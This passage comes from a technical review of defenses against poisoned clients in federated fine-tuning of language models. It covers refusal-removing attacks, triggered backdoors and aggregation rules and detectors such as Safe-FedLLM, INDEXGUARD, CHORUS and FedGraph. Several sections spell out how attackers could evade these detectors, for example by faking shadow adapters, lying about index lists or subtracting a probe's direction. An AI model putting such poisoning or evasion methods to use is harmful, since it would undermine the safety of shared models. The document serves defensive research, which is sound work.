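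Results were similar in larger federations. With 30% of 50 clients malicious, Krum scored 10.77 and DnC 12.88 on MD-Judge, compared with 11.35 for plain averaging. With 100 clients, Krum (14.04) and DnC (15.19) did slightly better than plain averaging (9.42), but all three scored far below the clean model's 54.62.

Ye and colleagues also examined the weights that FoolsGold, Krum, DnC and Residual gave to each client in a federation where four of ten clients held harmful data. All four gave some weight to malicious clients, and Krum gave zero weight to two honest ones.

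The rules did no better on Llama3.1-8B. With LMSYS-Chat, the best rule, Multi-Krum, recovered less than 6 of the 61 points lost to the attack. With WildChat, all seven rules scored below plain averaging (FedAvg), including LASA, a 2025 rule that sparsifies updates and filters them layer by layer, which scored 5.38. The gaps are small, and all seven comparisons share one FedAvg run, so a single lucky baseline could have produced the whole pattern. It is safer to read this as no benefit than as harm.

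The Qwen results are quite different. Multi-Krum raised the MD-Judge score in all four data pairings, by 15 to 30 points. FoolsGold raised it by 14 to 20 points in three pairings and lowered it by 7.5 in the fourth, while the trimmed mean and Residual were mostly close to plain averaging. These figures, from Tao and colleagues' own appendix, don't support their broad conclusion that traditional statistical defenses fail on adapters. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, Multi-Krum and FoolsGold scored slightly above two of the three versions of their proposed detector.

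The difference between the two models may come more from their sensitivity to the remaining poison than from how much poison Multi-Krum removed. On Llama3.1-8B with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, Multi-Krum with three malicious clients scored 20.58, almost the same as plain averaging with two (20.77). On Qwen, it scored 59.04, between plain averaging's scores with three malicious clients (44.23) and with two (66.92). On both models, Multi-Krum may have had roughly the effect of removing one malicious client. Removing one helps Qwen much more, because Qwen's safety declines gradually as the malicious share grows, while Llama loses most of its safety to the first two malicious clients. This explanation doesn't fit Llama with WildChat, where Multi-Krum made safety slightly worse.

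Even when Multi-Krum worked well, as it did with Qwen, the model still gave unsafe answers to about four in ten harmful requests in every pairing, compared with about one in twenty without malicious clients. Multi-Krum did not clearly reduce helpfulness. Qwen's MT-1 score on LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails was 5.16 with Multi-Krum and 5.15 with plain averaging.

### Removing refusal when every client uploads

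Li, Ngai and colleagues tested the rules under easier conditions in their 2024 experiments. All 15 clients uploaded in every round and only three were malicious, so honest clients always had a four-to-one majority. They fine-tuned Phi-3.5-Mini for 20 rounds and compared plain averaging with the median, DnC, the geometric median and ClippedClustering. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the uploads. ClippedClustering limits the size of each update, groups clients by the direction of their updates and averages the larger group.

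The honest clients held only medical questions, only mathematics problems, or a mixture, with six clients holding each type. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench, so lower is better. The original model scored 1.3%.

| Rule | Medicine only | Mathematics only | Six medicine, six mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 83.5 | 49.5 | 77.5 |
| Median | 84.5 | 40.5 | 80.0 |
| Geometric median | 83.5 | 46.5 | 76.0 |
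| DnC | 1.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| ClippedClustering | 0.0 | 3.0 | 81.0 |

The median and the geometric median hardly helped anywhere. Three malicious clients among fifteen can shift the median of a parameter only slightly, from between the sixth and seventh of the twelve honest values to the eighth at most. But a small shift in millions of parameters, repeated in the same direction for 20 rounds, may well be enough to undo refusals. It is also possible that the malicious values are not extreme, in which case the median has no outliers to exclude.

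ClippedClustering stopped the attack on both kinds of uniform data. It also preserved most of the model's existing medical ability when the honest clients trained on mathematics. Accuracy on medical questions fell from 56.9% to 26.2% under plain averaging but only to 53.0% under ClippedClustering, perhaps because it changed the model less overall.

All the rules failed on the mixed data, and Li, Ngai and colleagues attribute the failure of DnC and ClippedClustering to heterogeneity. The mix of clients supports this explanation. Honest clients make up 80% of the total, but the mathematics and medical clients make up only 40% each, so a clustering rule has no single honest majority group to find. If the server splits the uploads into two groups and the malicious clients are grouped with the medical ones, the larger group has nine members, three of them malicious. The server then discards the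 six mathematics clients, which raises the malicious share from a fifth to a third.

The accuracy figures suggest that ClippedClustering may have dropped mathematics clients and DnC medical ones. Under ClippedClustering, the mixed model did slightly better on medicine than under plain averaging (61.1% against 59.5%) and slightly worse on mathematics (81.3% against 82.8%). Under DnC, its medical accuracy was 52.0%, below that of the original model, and its mathematics accuracy was 83.2%, a little above plain averaging. DnC finds the direction in which the uploads differ most, and in this federation that direction may separate medical from mathematics clients rather than honest from malicious ones. Confirming either guess would require a record of which clients each rule removed.

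Heterogeneity can't be the whole explanation, because DnC also failed when all the honest clients held mathematics data. Attack success was 85.5% with DnC, compared with 49.5% with plain averaging. DnC probably removed honest clients there too, though it's unclear why this would happen with mathematics data and not with medical data. Testing DnC only on medical data would not have revealed the problem.

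These results come from one run per cell on one small model, but differences of 80 points are far too large to be explained by the sampling of test prompts. They also show that at least one older rule can detect refusal-removing updates almost perfectly when each round has enough uploads and the honest clients are similar.

### Backdoors

Most of the evidence on how older rules compare against backdoors in language models comes from a 2026 workshop paper by Chen, Xu and colleagues. They tested FLAME and FreqFed, which clusters clients on the low-frequency components of their updates, in the same federation as the undefended runs described earlier. Four of the ten clients were malicious, and half of each malicious client's data was poisoned.

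The table gives attack success (%) with the trigger present, averaged over the same five kinds of backdoor as the undefended results above. In the last three rows, the attacker wants the model to mislabel the sentiment of a film review.

| Attacker's aim and model | FedAvg | FLAME | FreqFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment, Llama2-7B-Chat | 68 | 74 | 72 |
| Negative sentiment, Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 32 | 33 |
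| Negative sentiment, Mistral-7B | 24 | 17 | 24 |
| Refusal, Llama2-7B-Chat | 61 | 59 | 60 |
| Refusal, Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 55 | 55 |
| Refusal, Mistral-7B | 32 | 26 | 30 |
| Wrong label, Llama2-7B-Chat | 72 | 76 | 68 |
| Wrong label, Qwen2.5-7B | 70 | 83 | 68 |
| Wrong label, Mistral-7B | 61 | 69 | 65 |

Neither FLAME nor FreqFed provided useful protection. FLAME noticeably lowered average attack success only on Mistral in the first two tasks, and raised it on all three models in the labeling task. On Mistral, results for individual backdoors differed widely from the average. With FreqFed, for example, the triggered refusal rate ranged from 1% to 84%.

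Chen, Xu and colleagues also counted which clients the rules excluded in the negative-sentiment task on Llama. Averaged over the five backdoors, FLAME excluded 19% of the malicious uploads and 49.5% of the honest ones. (The paper gives the first figure as 15.94%, but its five individual results average 19%.) With four malicious and six honest clients, that leaves about 3.2 malicious and 3.0 honest uploads per round, so filtering raised the malicious share from 40% to slightly more than half. FreqFed excluded 23% of the malicious uploads and 52% of the honest ones, with much the same effect.

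The researchers attribute this to malicious clients sharing an objective and producing similar updates, while honest updates scatter. The same situation arises in the Krum example, except that here the clustering step makes the mistake. Among the older rules, FoolsGold makes the assumption that best fits this observation, since it lowers the weight of clients that are too similar. The paper does not test FoolsGold, Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or DnC.

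The paper tests RFA, an aggregation rule based on the geometric median. Triggered success remained between 47% and 91% across the five backdoors. With FLAME's noise step alone, triggered success remained between 47% and 87%. Much heavier noise, of the kind used for differential privacy, reduced it to zero for every backdoor but turned the model's answers into gibberish.

These results may be unreliable. The models trained with FLAME and FreqFed had perplexities of about 101,000 and 459,000 on the paper's utility test, so they may have been broken in the same way as the undefended model. The refusal results are also oddly uniform. On Qwen, the success rate of each of the five backdoors was 1.4 to 1.6 points lower with FLAME than with plain averaging, and separate training runs would normally vary more than that.

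Zhao, Hu and Liu, by contrast, found that both Krum and FreqFed blocked their backdoors when only a minority of clients held poisoned data. FreqFed therefore worked in their study and failed in Chen's, although both used Llama-2-7B and a minority of malicious or affected clients. The setups differ in ways that could matter. Zhao's affected clients poisoned a tenth of their data and did not enlarge their updates, and all the clients answered similar kinds of questions, while Chen's team gave clients different mixtures of short and long texts. If honest updates vary more in Chen's federation, a clustering rule like FreqFed would have more trouble there. Testing both attacks against one implementation of FreqFed, on the same honest data, would show whether the data or the code is responsible.

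### Making the model worse in general

The rules do better against malicious clients that only try to ruin the model. In *FedLNS*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models from scratch across 200 clients, with 20 uploads per round. Malicious clients kept their input text but replaced every target token with a random one. The researchers measured the damage by perplexity.

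The table shows how much perplexity increased when the share of malicious clients rose from zero to 40%, for a GPT-style model on WikiText with similar data on every client.

| Rule | Increase in perplexity (%) |
|---|---|
| FedAvg | 27.97 |
| Size limit on each update | 48.32 |
| Trimmed mean | 36.05 |
| Median | 17.95 |
| Multi-Krum | 16.72 |
| FLAME | 15.15 |

Multi-Krum reduced the damage by 40% and FLAME by 46%, and the median did nearly as well. The researchers gave Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean the true share of malicious clients, which a real server wouldn't know, yet the trimmed mean still did worse than plain averaging. Limiting the size of updates did worst, perhaps because it also limited the honest updates that would have helped repair the damage.

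These percentages are relative to each rule's own performance without an attack, so a rule that trains a poor model even then can look robust. The results also come from the best checkpoint of each run, chosen by test loss, which probably understates the damage under every rule.

The random-token attack is easier for these rules to counter than the removal of refusals. Random tokens lack the patterns found in honest text, so the malicious updates should conflict with the honest ones over most of the model, whereas updates trained on fluent harmful answers may point in much the same direction as honest ones.

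The larger number of uploads also helps. When 40% of clients are malicious, they outnumber honest ones among the sampled clients in roughly 11% of rounds if the server draws 20 of 200, compared with 33% if it draws three of ten, as in Ye's and Tao's setup. A rule that needs an honest majority should therefore work more often in this federation, even if nothing else changes.

Heterogeneous data did limited harm when Li, Park and colleagues repeated the 40% test with a narrower slice of the text for each client. The perplexity of the best of the six baselines rose by 9% for the GPT-style model, from 1,450 to 1,580, and by 1% and 2% for the BERT-style and LLaMA-style models. These effects are mild compared with the collapse of DnC and ClippedClustering on mixed medical and mathematics data. But the clients in *FedLNS* sent updates to every parameter of small, weak models, and the GPT-style model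 had a perplexity of about 1,250 even without an attack, so the result is a poor guide to adapters on a capable pretrained model.

### Choosing a rule by type of attack

Against general degradation, Multi-Krum and FLAME are reasonable choices on the evidence from *FedLNS*, especially in a federation that collects many uploads per round.

The most promising results against the removal of refusals came from ClippedClustering with uniform honest data and Multi-Krum on Qwen. Neither result held in every other setting that researchers tried, and DnC went from blocking the attack to worsening it when only the subject of the honest clients' data changed. Before relying on any of these rules, a server would have to simulate the attack with its own base model and data similar to its clients', and repeat the test when a new kind of client joined.

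The two sources conflict on backdoors, and a server that doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell afterward which one's findings apply to its own federation.

None of these comparisons includes the attack in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, which caused topic-specific refusals with unusually small updates. Krum might even be more likely to select such updates, because small updates from the same starting point tend to lie close to one another.

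The malicious clients in the comparisons on pretrained models also made little effort to defeat the rules, at most enlarging their updates slightly. A client that knew the server used Krum could place its update as in the worked example, close to those of its accomplices and just inside the spread of the honest updates. Multi-Krum and ClippedClustering did well against attackers who did not try this, so their results are closer to a best case than to an estimate of how the rules would perform against an attacker who knew which one the server used.

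## Trials of detectors that score each client's adapter

Robust aggregation rules mainly compare the distances between clients' uploads. A server can also score each client's adapter on something more specific, such as the change that harmful training causes in one layer or how readily the model refuses when prompted. Safe-FedLLM, the defense that Tao and colleagues compared with the older rules, scores adapters this way to counter attacks that remove refusals.

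### How Safe-FedLLM scores a client

Tao and colleagues train a classifier before the federation begins. They simulate client training with the settings the real clients will use, make half the simulated clients malicious, and keep the updates from the first ten rounds. At each local step $t$ they take the change in the $B$ factors of the model's first layer since local training began, $B_t - B_0$. They join the entries into one list $x$, divide it by its length so that only its direction counts, and fit a logistic regression:

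$$s = \sigma(a^\top \tilde x + c), \qquad \tilde x = x/\lVert x\rVert.$$

Here $a$ and $c$ are learned, $\sigma$ maps any number to the range 0 to 1, and $s$ is the estimated probability that the update is malicious. The probe stays fixed during the real training and flags a step when $s$ reaches 0.8.

The probe uses very little of the upload. For Llama3.1-8B at rank 8, the reported 3.41 million trainable parameters match adapters on the query and value attention matrices in each of 32 layers. The first layer's $B$ factors would then have 40,960 entries, about 1.2% of the total.

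The adapter's starting values matter a great deal. To first order, one training step changes $B$ by a multiple of $GA^\top$, where $G$ is the gradient for the full weight matrix, so the same data changes $B$ differently if $A$ starts from different random numbers. Tao and colleagues therefore give all clients the same initial adapter they used to train the probe. They also expect a probe trained for one base model to work poorly on another, even with identical training data.

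They turn the probe's output into a client weight $w$ in three ways. The Step-Level variant keeps a running count of benign steps, $\alpha$, and of malicious ones, $\beta$. When a client takes part in a round with $b$ benign and $m$ malicious steps, the server updates

$$\alpha \leftarrow 0.95\,\alpha + b, \qquad \beta \leftarrow 0.95\,\beta + m, \qquad w = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

Suppose both counts start at 1 and the probe labels 2 of a client's 10 steps benign and 8 malicious. Then $\alpha$ = 2.95, $\beta$ = 8.95 and $w$ = 2.95 / 11.9, or about 0.25. An honest client with ten steps labeled benign gets $w$ of about 0.92. In a round with this malicious client and two such honest ones, the malicious client's share of the average falls from a third to about 12%.

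The Client-Level variant scores only the final update of the round, passes $s$ through a calibration curve, and averages the result over all the rounds the client has taken part in. The curve is lenient, since by its formula an update with $s = 0.5$ gets a weight of 0.63 and one with $s = 1$ still gets 0.13.

In the Shadow-Level variant, every client trains a second LoRA adapter alongside the real one, at a constant learning rate. The server uses this shadow adapter only for detection. If the probe flags a fraction $\rho$ of its steps, the client's weight is $(1-\rho)^7$. One flagged step in ten cuts the weight to 0.48, and eight in ten cut it to about 0.00001.

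The server then averages as in FedAvg, with each client's example count multiplied by its weight. The weighting fails when every client in a round is malicious, because rescaling three tiny weights to sum to one gives each client a third again. The server therefore keeps the old model whenever the average weight is below 0.2. All three sampled clients are malicious in fewer than 1% of rounds when three of the ten clients are malicious, and in about 8% when five are. The rule can still miss such a round, since three copies of the Step-Level client in the worked example would average 0.25 and the server would accept their update in full.

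The probe's precision declines over training as the learning rate falls and the shared model changes. Step-Level and Client-Level therefore update the weights only in the first 20 of the 100 rounds, then freeze them. Tao and colleagues consider freezing the weights unnecessary for the shadow adapter, which does not follow the shared model.

### Results at 30% malicious clients and above

The table gives MD-Judge safety rates (%) with three malicious clients in ten. "Clean" means plain averaging with no malicious clients.

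| Model, honest data, malicious data | Clean | FedAvg | Step-Level | Client-Level | Shadow-Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 75.77 | 14.81 | 76.35 | 65.96 | 77.12 |
| Llama3.1-8B, WildChat, BeaverTails | 53.85 | 7.88 | 52.50 | 54.81 | 51.35 |
| Llama3.1-8B, LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | 75.77 | 12.31 | 74.42 | 78.08 | 79.04 |
| Llama3.1-8B, WildChat, MaliciousGen | 52.69 | 5.77 | 52.50 | 55.77 | 51.35 |
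| Qwen2.5-7B, LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | 96.15 | 44.23 | 58.46 | 56.73 | 96.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat, BeaverTails | 95.00 | 37.69 | 72.12 | 75.77 | 95.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LMSYS-Chat, MaliciousGen | 96.73 | 31.35 | 92.12 | 73.27 | 96.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WildChat, MaliciousGen | 95.77 | 26.35 | 95.38 | 95.77 | 96.35 |

On Llama3.1-8B, all three variants recover most or all of the safety that the attack removes, while the older rules recover almost none. Shadow-Level stays within 3.3 points of the clean score in every row. The other two are much weaker on Qwen when the malicious clients use BeaverTails, and with LMSYS-Chat as the honest data, four older rules beat them, the best being DnC at 67.12. Tao and colleagues give detection rates only for Llama, so it is unclear whether the probe missed malicious clients on Qwen or detected them but left them too much weight.

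With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails on Llama, Shadow-Level scores between 75.0 and 77.3 as the malicious share rises from 20% to 50%, while FedAvg falls to 7.69. The results are worse with WildChat. At a 50% share, Shadow-Level scores 41.54, Client-Level 36.92 and Step-Level 35.00, against 53.85 for the clean model and 5.00 for FedAvg. The probe flagged 99.35% of the malicious steps and no honest ones in that run, so missed detections can't explain Shadow-Level's drop. A likelier cause is that only five honest clients remain, with half the data and half the refusals. A run with those five clients alone would show how much safety a perfect detector could preserve.

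The detection rates are based on few uploads. Client-Level caught 100% of malicious uploads in every Llama setting and wrongly flagged between 2.5% and 17% of honest ones. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 60 uploads, from 20 rounds of three clients. If that is the sample, then at a 30% malicious share the detector caught 20 out of 20 malicious uploads, all from the same three clients. Even if those uploads were independent, the true miss rate could be as high as about 14%.

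Some of the differences between variants may also be chance. With LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails, Client-Level scores 76.92, 65.96, 56.92 and 74.42 when 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of clients are malicious. An attack by half the clients should not do less harm than one by 40% of them, so single runs seem to vary by ten points or more. The gap between 65.96 and 77.12 at the 30% share is within that range.

The defense adds five minutes to a training run of two hours and 35 minutes, but its shadow adapter doubles GPU memory use from 20.62 to 41.24 GB. Helpfulness mostly holds steady, except for Step-Level on Llama with WildChat and BeaverTails, where the MT-1 score stays near 3 at every malicious share, about a point below the clean model's 4.17.

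### Harmful data or unfamiliar data?

The probe's training and test data all seem to come from the same four collections. Tao and colleagues remove overlapping samples, so the probe isn't tested on examples it was trained on. But they report no test on attack data from another source, so it is unclear what the probe has learned to separate.

The honest clients' chatbot logs differ from the malicious clients' data in length, format and style as well as harmfulness. BeaverTails also contains safe answers, so an easy test is to give an honest client the safe part and see whether the probe flags it. If it does, the probe is detecting the dataset rather than harmfulness. The opposite test would check whether the probe misses a malicious client whose harmful examples look like ordinary chat logs.

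A linear classifier could also flag honest clients with specialized data. A hospital's notes resemble neither the chat logs nor the harmful answers, yet the classifier has to place the hospital's adapter on one side of its boundary. Tao and colleagues don't test specialized honest clients, backdoors or topic-specific refusals. A client that poisons a tenth of its data would presumably send an update much closer to an honest one.

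The probe's fit to its training data is uninformative. If the simulation drew three clients per round, ten rounds of ten steps give only 300 examples, and a linear classifier with 40,960 inputs can separate 300 points under almost any labeling. The detection rates on later runs are the useful evidence, but those runs reuse the same kinds of data.

### What a dishonest client can fake

Step-Level needs $B$ after each of ten local steps, but an ordinary upload contains only the final state. Tao and colleagues do not say how the server gets the other nine. If clients send them, a malicious client can make them up, since only the tenth has to match its upload.

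Shadow-Level is even easier to fool. The shadow adapter has no effect on the shared model, so a malicious client could train it on harmless data, train the real adapter on harmful data, and still get full weight. Shadow-Level has the best scores in the table because the malicious clients in the simulation train both adapters on the same data. To rely on it, the server would need proof that clients had done this.

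Client-Level needs nothing beyond the normal upload, so it is the only variant a server can run without trusting the client. A client could still evade it in two ways. The probe takes its input only from the first layer, so a client could train that layer on ordinary data and poison the other 31. Client weights also freeze after round 20, so a client could behave honestly until then and attack at full weight for the remaining 80 rounds. In larger federations, some clients may have no score to freeze. If the server draws three of 50 clients per round, about 29% will not have taken part by round 20. The server could fix some of this by scoring throughout and choosing the layer at random each round, but it would then need a probe for every layer and regular retraining. The trials include no client that tries either evasion.

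### Detection without labeled attacks

*FedLNS*, from Li and colleagues, avoids labeled examples by comparing clients' changes to the normalization layers, which rescale the model's internal signals. The server stores the latest change from every client that has participated. For each parameter, it takes the median of the stored changes, then divides a client's deviation from the median by the typical deviation. If the median change is 0.02 and the typical deviation is 0.01, a client with a change of 0.05 scores 3. The server then fits the current round's scores with one cluster and with two, and picks between them using a criterion that penalizes extra parameters. If it picks one cluster, it keeps every client. Otherwise it keeps the cluster nearer the median.

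*FedLNS* doesn't require the server to estimate the share of malicious clients, but it does require persistent client identities. With 200 clients and 20 uploads per round, screening starts once the bank holds 100 clients, which takes about seven rounds. The shared model does not change until then. When 40% of clients trained on incorrect target tokens, *FedLNS* gave lower perplexity than all six baselines on all three model types, with a largest reduction of 18.57%.

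The normalization-based detector would need changes to work on the attacks in the LoRA experiments, because LoRA normally leaves normalization parameters frozen and the upload contains no changes to them for the server to compare. Clients could train those parameters as well, since there are few of them, but a malicious client could then imitate honest values just as easily. Li and colleagues exclude such attackers from their threat model. They prove that normalization changes affect the model's token preferences, and that training converges if screening errors are small, but neither result implies that malicious clients leave distinctive changes.

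For federations that hide individual uploads, *INDEXGUARD* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026) proposes a signal that contains no parameter values. Each client lists the positions of the $K$ adapter entries that changed most. The server measures the overlap between two clients' lists, $|S_i\cap S_j|/K$, and groups clients with similar lists. It excludes any group, other than the largest, whose members' lists overlap unusually strongly. Only the remaining clients take part in secure aggregation, which reveals their summed update but not the individual ones.

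The method is based on the idea that clients planting the same backdoor change the same entries. In an example with 30 clients, nine of them malicious, the overlap between clients' lists of entries was 0.28 to 0.41 for two malicious clients, 0.20 to 0.29 for a malicious and an honest client, and 0.24 to 0.33 for two honest clients. Because these ranges overlap, the method depends on averages over groups rather than individual pairs.

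In the main tests, six of 30 clients were malicious, and each poisoned 5% of its data. Detection accuracy was between 98.2% and 100% across ten combinations of dataset and trigger. In the two federations that Dogani and colleagues ran to the end, the attack's success rate on triggered inputs stayed low with the defense but reached 100% without it. Accuracy on clean inputs fell from 0.921 to 0.895 in one and from 0.690 to 0.651 in the other, which they attribute to losing the malicious clients' clean data along with the poisoned data.

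A client can evade this detection by lying about its list. In one test, malicious clients trained on poison but reported lists that looked mostly benign. When only a tenth of the disputed positions came from the true list, accuracy fell to 71.2% and the area under the curve fell to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. If six of 30 clients were malicious here too, a detector that flagged nobody would have been right 80% of the time. Dogani and colleagues argue that evasion weakens the attack, because attack success without a defense was 55.1% for the best-disguised attackers and 82.4% for the least disguised. But the list never enters the average, so it is hard to see why a false one would weaken a backdoor, and the difference may come from something else in the setup. They propose a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a client show that its list comes from its update without revealing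 the update.

The method also assumes that malicious clients share a trigger and are in the minority. Dogani and colleagues argue that a shared trigger is the attacker's best choice. When three malicious clients in ten used the same trigger, attack success neared 99% by round nine, but it averaged 33.4% by round ten when each used a different one. Overlap within a group requires at least two members, so the server has no basis for flagging a malicious client that forms a group by itself. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, one malicious client in ten was enough to plant refusals on a topic.

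### Prompting the adapter

Anyone who receives an adapter can load it into the base model and check the model's answers. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, use this check in CHORUS, a defense for federations with no server. Each participant, or node, sends its adapter to a few neighbors and averages theirs into its own. In the paper's tests, the attacker plants a backdoor that makes the model refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic".

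The receivers don't know the trigger, so they test with a different word. They show the adapter two normal exchanges, then an instruction containing that word followed by a refusal, and then a new request with the same word. A backdoored adapter copies the demonstrated refusal more readily than a clean one. A receiver flags an adapter that refuses more than 25% of such prompts, and the adapter's receivers decide by majority vote.

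The other test looks for a memorized refusal sentence. The receivers collect phrases that the adapter tends to produce and measure how much more likely each becomes when the prompt includes it as an example. Suppose the example raises a phrase's average log-probability per token from −4.0 to −1.0 in the receiver's own adapter, a gain of 3.0, but only from −0.3 to −0.2 in the neighbor's, so the ratio of gains is 0.03. The phrase was already likely in the neighbor's adapter without the example, which suggests that the adapter had learned it. CHORUS rejects an adapter if it fails either test.

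In a 16-node network with one attacker and three neighbors per node, undefended attack success among the attacker's neighbors averaged 48% to 63% across two chat models and two datasets. CHORUS reduced it to at most 2.2%, about the same as when a simulated oracle rejected all of the attacker's adapters and no others. CHORUS rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. In the setting where Biswas and colleagues ran each test alone, the prompting test caught 90.3% of the attacker's adapters, the memorization test caught 91.8%, and the two together caught all of them. Attack success was about 2% with either test or both, so combining them added little protection.

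The comparison makes AlignIns, an older detector that checks the direction and signs of updates, look worse than it should. AlignIns rejected 34% to 37% of honest adapters, but the adapted version makes every node reject one adapter per round, so a node with three honest neighbors always loses a third of its honest adapters.

CHORUS takes 3.0 to 4.1 times as long as undefended training and needs an honest majority among every node's neighbors. A server could run the same tests in an ordinary federation if it can see each adapter separately. The larger limit is that both tests look for refusals, so an adapter that a malicious client has trained to refuse less would probably pass. To catch that client, the server would have to send each adapter harmful requests and count how often it complies. A single round of ten training steps may change the count only slightly, so the server might need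 many prompts per client to detect the change.

### Can the parameters reveal a malicious client?

Ye and colleagues argued that a server cannot tell malicious updates from honest ones by their parameters, but they compared whole updates without labels. Tao's probe is trained on labeled examples to identify which parts of an update help distinguish the two.

Labels can make malicious updates much easier to detect, as a simplified calculation illustrates. Suppose honest and malicious updates differ by 20 units along one direction, and each of 40,960 entries also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two honest updates averages 81,920 and varies by about 572 from pair to pair. The average is only 400 higher between an honest and a malicious update, so a server comparing three uploads by distance could not reliably pick out the malicious one. A classifier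 could estimate the direction by subtracting the average of 150 labeled honest updates from that of 150 labeled malicious ones. The estimate would be rough, but the two groups would still lie about 13 standard deviations apart along it. Real updates don't vary evenly in all directions, so the contrast between the two methods carries over to them but the specific figures don't.

On this evidence, Ye's claim is too strong for the attack both teams studied. Tao's federation uses the same four datasets as Ye's, and Tao's probe, a single linear function of the first layer's $B$ factors, detected nearly every malicious upload on Llama. Ye's claim may still hold late in training, when the probe is less precise.

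Detecting malicious clients doesn't always require labeled adapters. Dogani and colleagues identified them using only the overlap in the positions of their largest changes. This matched PEFTGuard, a classifier trained on labeled adapters, with average accuracies of 99.4% and 100% on two groups of tasks against PEFTGuard's 99% and 100%. But those clients shared a trigger that honest clients lacked. The study did not test whether clients that share the goal of removing refusals also overlap in this way.

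Researchers could settle the remaining questions by running a distance comparison and a probe on the same uploads at rounds 1, 20 and 100, with some honest clients holding harmless data from the same sources the attack uses. They would also need to include attackers that try to hide. A linear probe is easy to evade once its weights $a$ are known, and a client with the initial adapter and similar public data could train a good imitation of the probe. The client would then subtract the component along $a$, one direction out of 40,960, from its first-layer update and send everything else unchanged.

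## Trials of defenses that compare clients with one another

A trained probe needs labeled examples of harmful adapters, and it may miss an attack that resembles none of them. Some researchers avoid labels by comparing the clients in a round with one another. Of these defenses, *FedGraph*, the backdoor defense that Chen and colleagues compared with FLAME and FreqFed, has the most evidence on language models. It is based on the pattern they blame for the failure of those older rules: malicious clients share one goal and send similar updates, while honest clients have varied goals and send more scattered ones. Krum favors updates that resemble one another, whereas FedGraph tries to treat that resemblance as a sign of attack.

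### How FedGraph builds and uses its graph

In each round, the server subtracts the shared model from every upload and computes the cosine similarity of each pair of changes. It then draws a graph with one node per client and links two clients if their similarity exceeds 0.8. From the graph it takes three numbers for each client:

- Degree is the number of clients it has links to.
- Betweenness is how often it lies on the shortest path between two other clients, so it is high for a client that bridges separate groups.
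- Closeness is the inverse of its total distance to the other clients along the links.

These numbers form the client's fingerprint and replace an update of almost 17 million entries. The server clusters the fingerprints with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and labels everything else an outlier. A group must contain at least $n/2+1$ of the $n$ clients. The server gives outliers zero weight and averages the rest.

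Suppose three of six clients send similar updates, and the other three send updates unlike any other client's. Each of the similar clients is linked to the other two, so its degree is 2, while the isolated clients have degree 0. Betweenness is 0 for all six. If each link counts as a distance of 1, closeness is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 for a linked client and 0, by convention, for an isolated one. Each linked client therefore has the fingerprint (2, 0, 0.5), and each isolated client has (0, 0, 0).

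The isolated clients have unrelated updates but identical fingerprints, so they form a perfectly tight group. Scattered honest clients can therefore outvote coordinated malicious ones. In this example, though, a group needs at least four members and neither has enough, so the server has no basis for choosing. If two more isolated clients join, the minimum rises to five, the isolated clients meet it, and the server drops the three clients that agree.

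The server looks for the most common kind of fingerprint, whether or not the clients that have it disagree with one another. Chen and colleagues publish the fingerprints from two example rounds, each with four malicious clients and six honest ones. In one round the honest clients are isolated, as the premise predicts. In the other, the honest clients are all linked to one another and have a degree of 5, while the malicious clients have a degree of 3. The honest clients agree in that round too, and the server selects them because they outnumber the malicious ones.

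Betweenness is zero for all ten clients in both example rounds, yet removing it from the fingerprint hurt detection more than removing either of the other numbers, lowering the share of malicious uploads caught from 95.5% to 84.5%. Chen and colleagues say this is because malicious clients often bridge honest groups, but neither example shows such bridging. The published closeness values fit a standard formula only if similarity is used as the distance, which would place the most similar clients farthest apart.

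### What FedGraph achieved

The tests used the same federation as the trials of the older rules, with four of ten clients malicious. They covered five kinds of trigger: the made-up word "BadMagic", one word chosen at random from a set of three, all three of those words together, the phrase "Discussing OpenAI", and the phrase "Current year: 2024". The table gives the mean attack success across the five kinds, with the trigger present, under plain averaging and under FedGraph.

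| Attacker's aim | Llama2-7B-Chat (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 68 / 0 | 34 / 0 | 24 / 1 |
| Refusal | 61 / 7 | 56 / 2 | 32 / 1 |
| Answering harmful requests | 47 / 7 | 32 / 0 | 43 / 9 |
| Wrong label | 72 / 41 | 70 / 39 | 61 / 42 |

Chen and colleagues claim in their abstract that attack success is below 10%. That holds for the averages in the first three rows, but six of the 45 individual results behind them are 10% or higher, and the highest is 21%. It doesn't hold for wrong labels. The rates there are about the same without the trigger (40%, 41% and 38%), so the trigger has lost most of its effect, and the remaining successes are probably film reviews that the model labels negative anyway.

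FedGraph also lowered the rate at which Llama answered harmful requests that contained no trigger, from 44% to below 1%. It might help against clients that simply remove refusals, although Chen and colleagues did not test such an attack separately. FedGraph reportedly caught 95.5% of malicious uploads and wrongly excluded 2.33% of honest ones, but these rates come from one task on one model.

The evidence that FedGraph preserves normal performance is weak. Its model had a perplexity of 353, compared with about 256,000 under plain averaging, but 353 is still very high for a 7-billion-parameter model. Its BLEU score, which measures word overlap with reference answers on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.013, compared with 0.010 under plain averaging. Chen and colleagues conclude that FedGraph preserves the main task, but their utility results don't include a comparison with a federation that has no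 malicious clients, which they would need to support that conclusion.

Chen and colleagues argue that an informed attacker faces a dilemma, because using fewer clients or less poison weakens the backdoor, and doubling the size of the malicious updates made the model produce gibberish. There is a third option. Suppose each malicious client sends the same useful update $m$ plus its own random noise $e$, at right angles to $m$ and to everyone else's noise. The similarity of two such updates is

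$$\frac{|m|^2}{|m|^2+|e|^2},$$

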